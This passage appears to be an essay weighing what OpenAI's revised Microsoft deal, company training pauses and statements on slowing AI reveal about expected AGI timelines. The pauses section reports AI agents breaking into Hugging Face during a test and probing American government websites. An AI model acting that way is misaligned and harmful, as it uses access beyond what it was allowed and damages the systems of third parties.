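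Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in the same deal. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The person added that Microsoft no longer had to fear the clause. So Microsoft took the possibility that the clause would be triggered seriously enough to trade exclusivity for its removal, but it need not have expected AGI soon. With so much money at stake, even a 5% chance would be worth guarding against, and so would the risk of a long lawsuit about what "AGI" means.

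OpenAI's side of the bargain is more revealing, because in April it gave up a term that would have let its payments to Microsoft end once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its sales. On annualised revenue of $40 billion, which OpenAI had passed by August, that would come to $8 billion a year before the cap. In August, Sam Altman said he expected an internal AGI by the end of the year.

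A company that expected AGI within months would have wanted a lot in return for giving up the exit, while one that expected no AGI before 2030 would have lost nothing by it. OpenAI did get a lot in return, including the freedom to sell through other cloud providers, which probably made possible a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. It may also have doubted that a panel would agree with Altman about what counts as AGI. The contract is still some evidence that OpenAI didn't expect outside experts to confirm AGI soon.

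### Pauses and the case against slowing down

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work, which can put a company at a disadvantage when rivals carry on. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, a decision the Associated Press linked to agents probing American government websites.

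These pauses show that the companies feared something their current systems might do, but they are little evidence of what the companies believe about AGI. A firm whose software breaks into other people's computers has good legal and commercial reasons to switch it off, even if the firm expects the next version to be only slightly better. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI had released another Astra model by November.

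Amodei's call that September to slow the whole industry is better evidence, because he was worried about what AI would soon become. But most of what he asked for depended on rivals and governments. The step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. That is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping, and a chief executive who expected AGI in 2045 could agree to it to keep good relations with regulators.

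Opposition to a slowdown is no better a guide to when someone expects AGI. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). Someone might say this because they expect AGI in 2028 and want America to build it first, or because they expect only better office software and see no reason to slow down. Zuckerberg also suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Yet Alexandr Wang, who runs AI for him, warned of superintelligence two months later.
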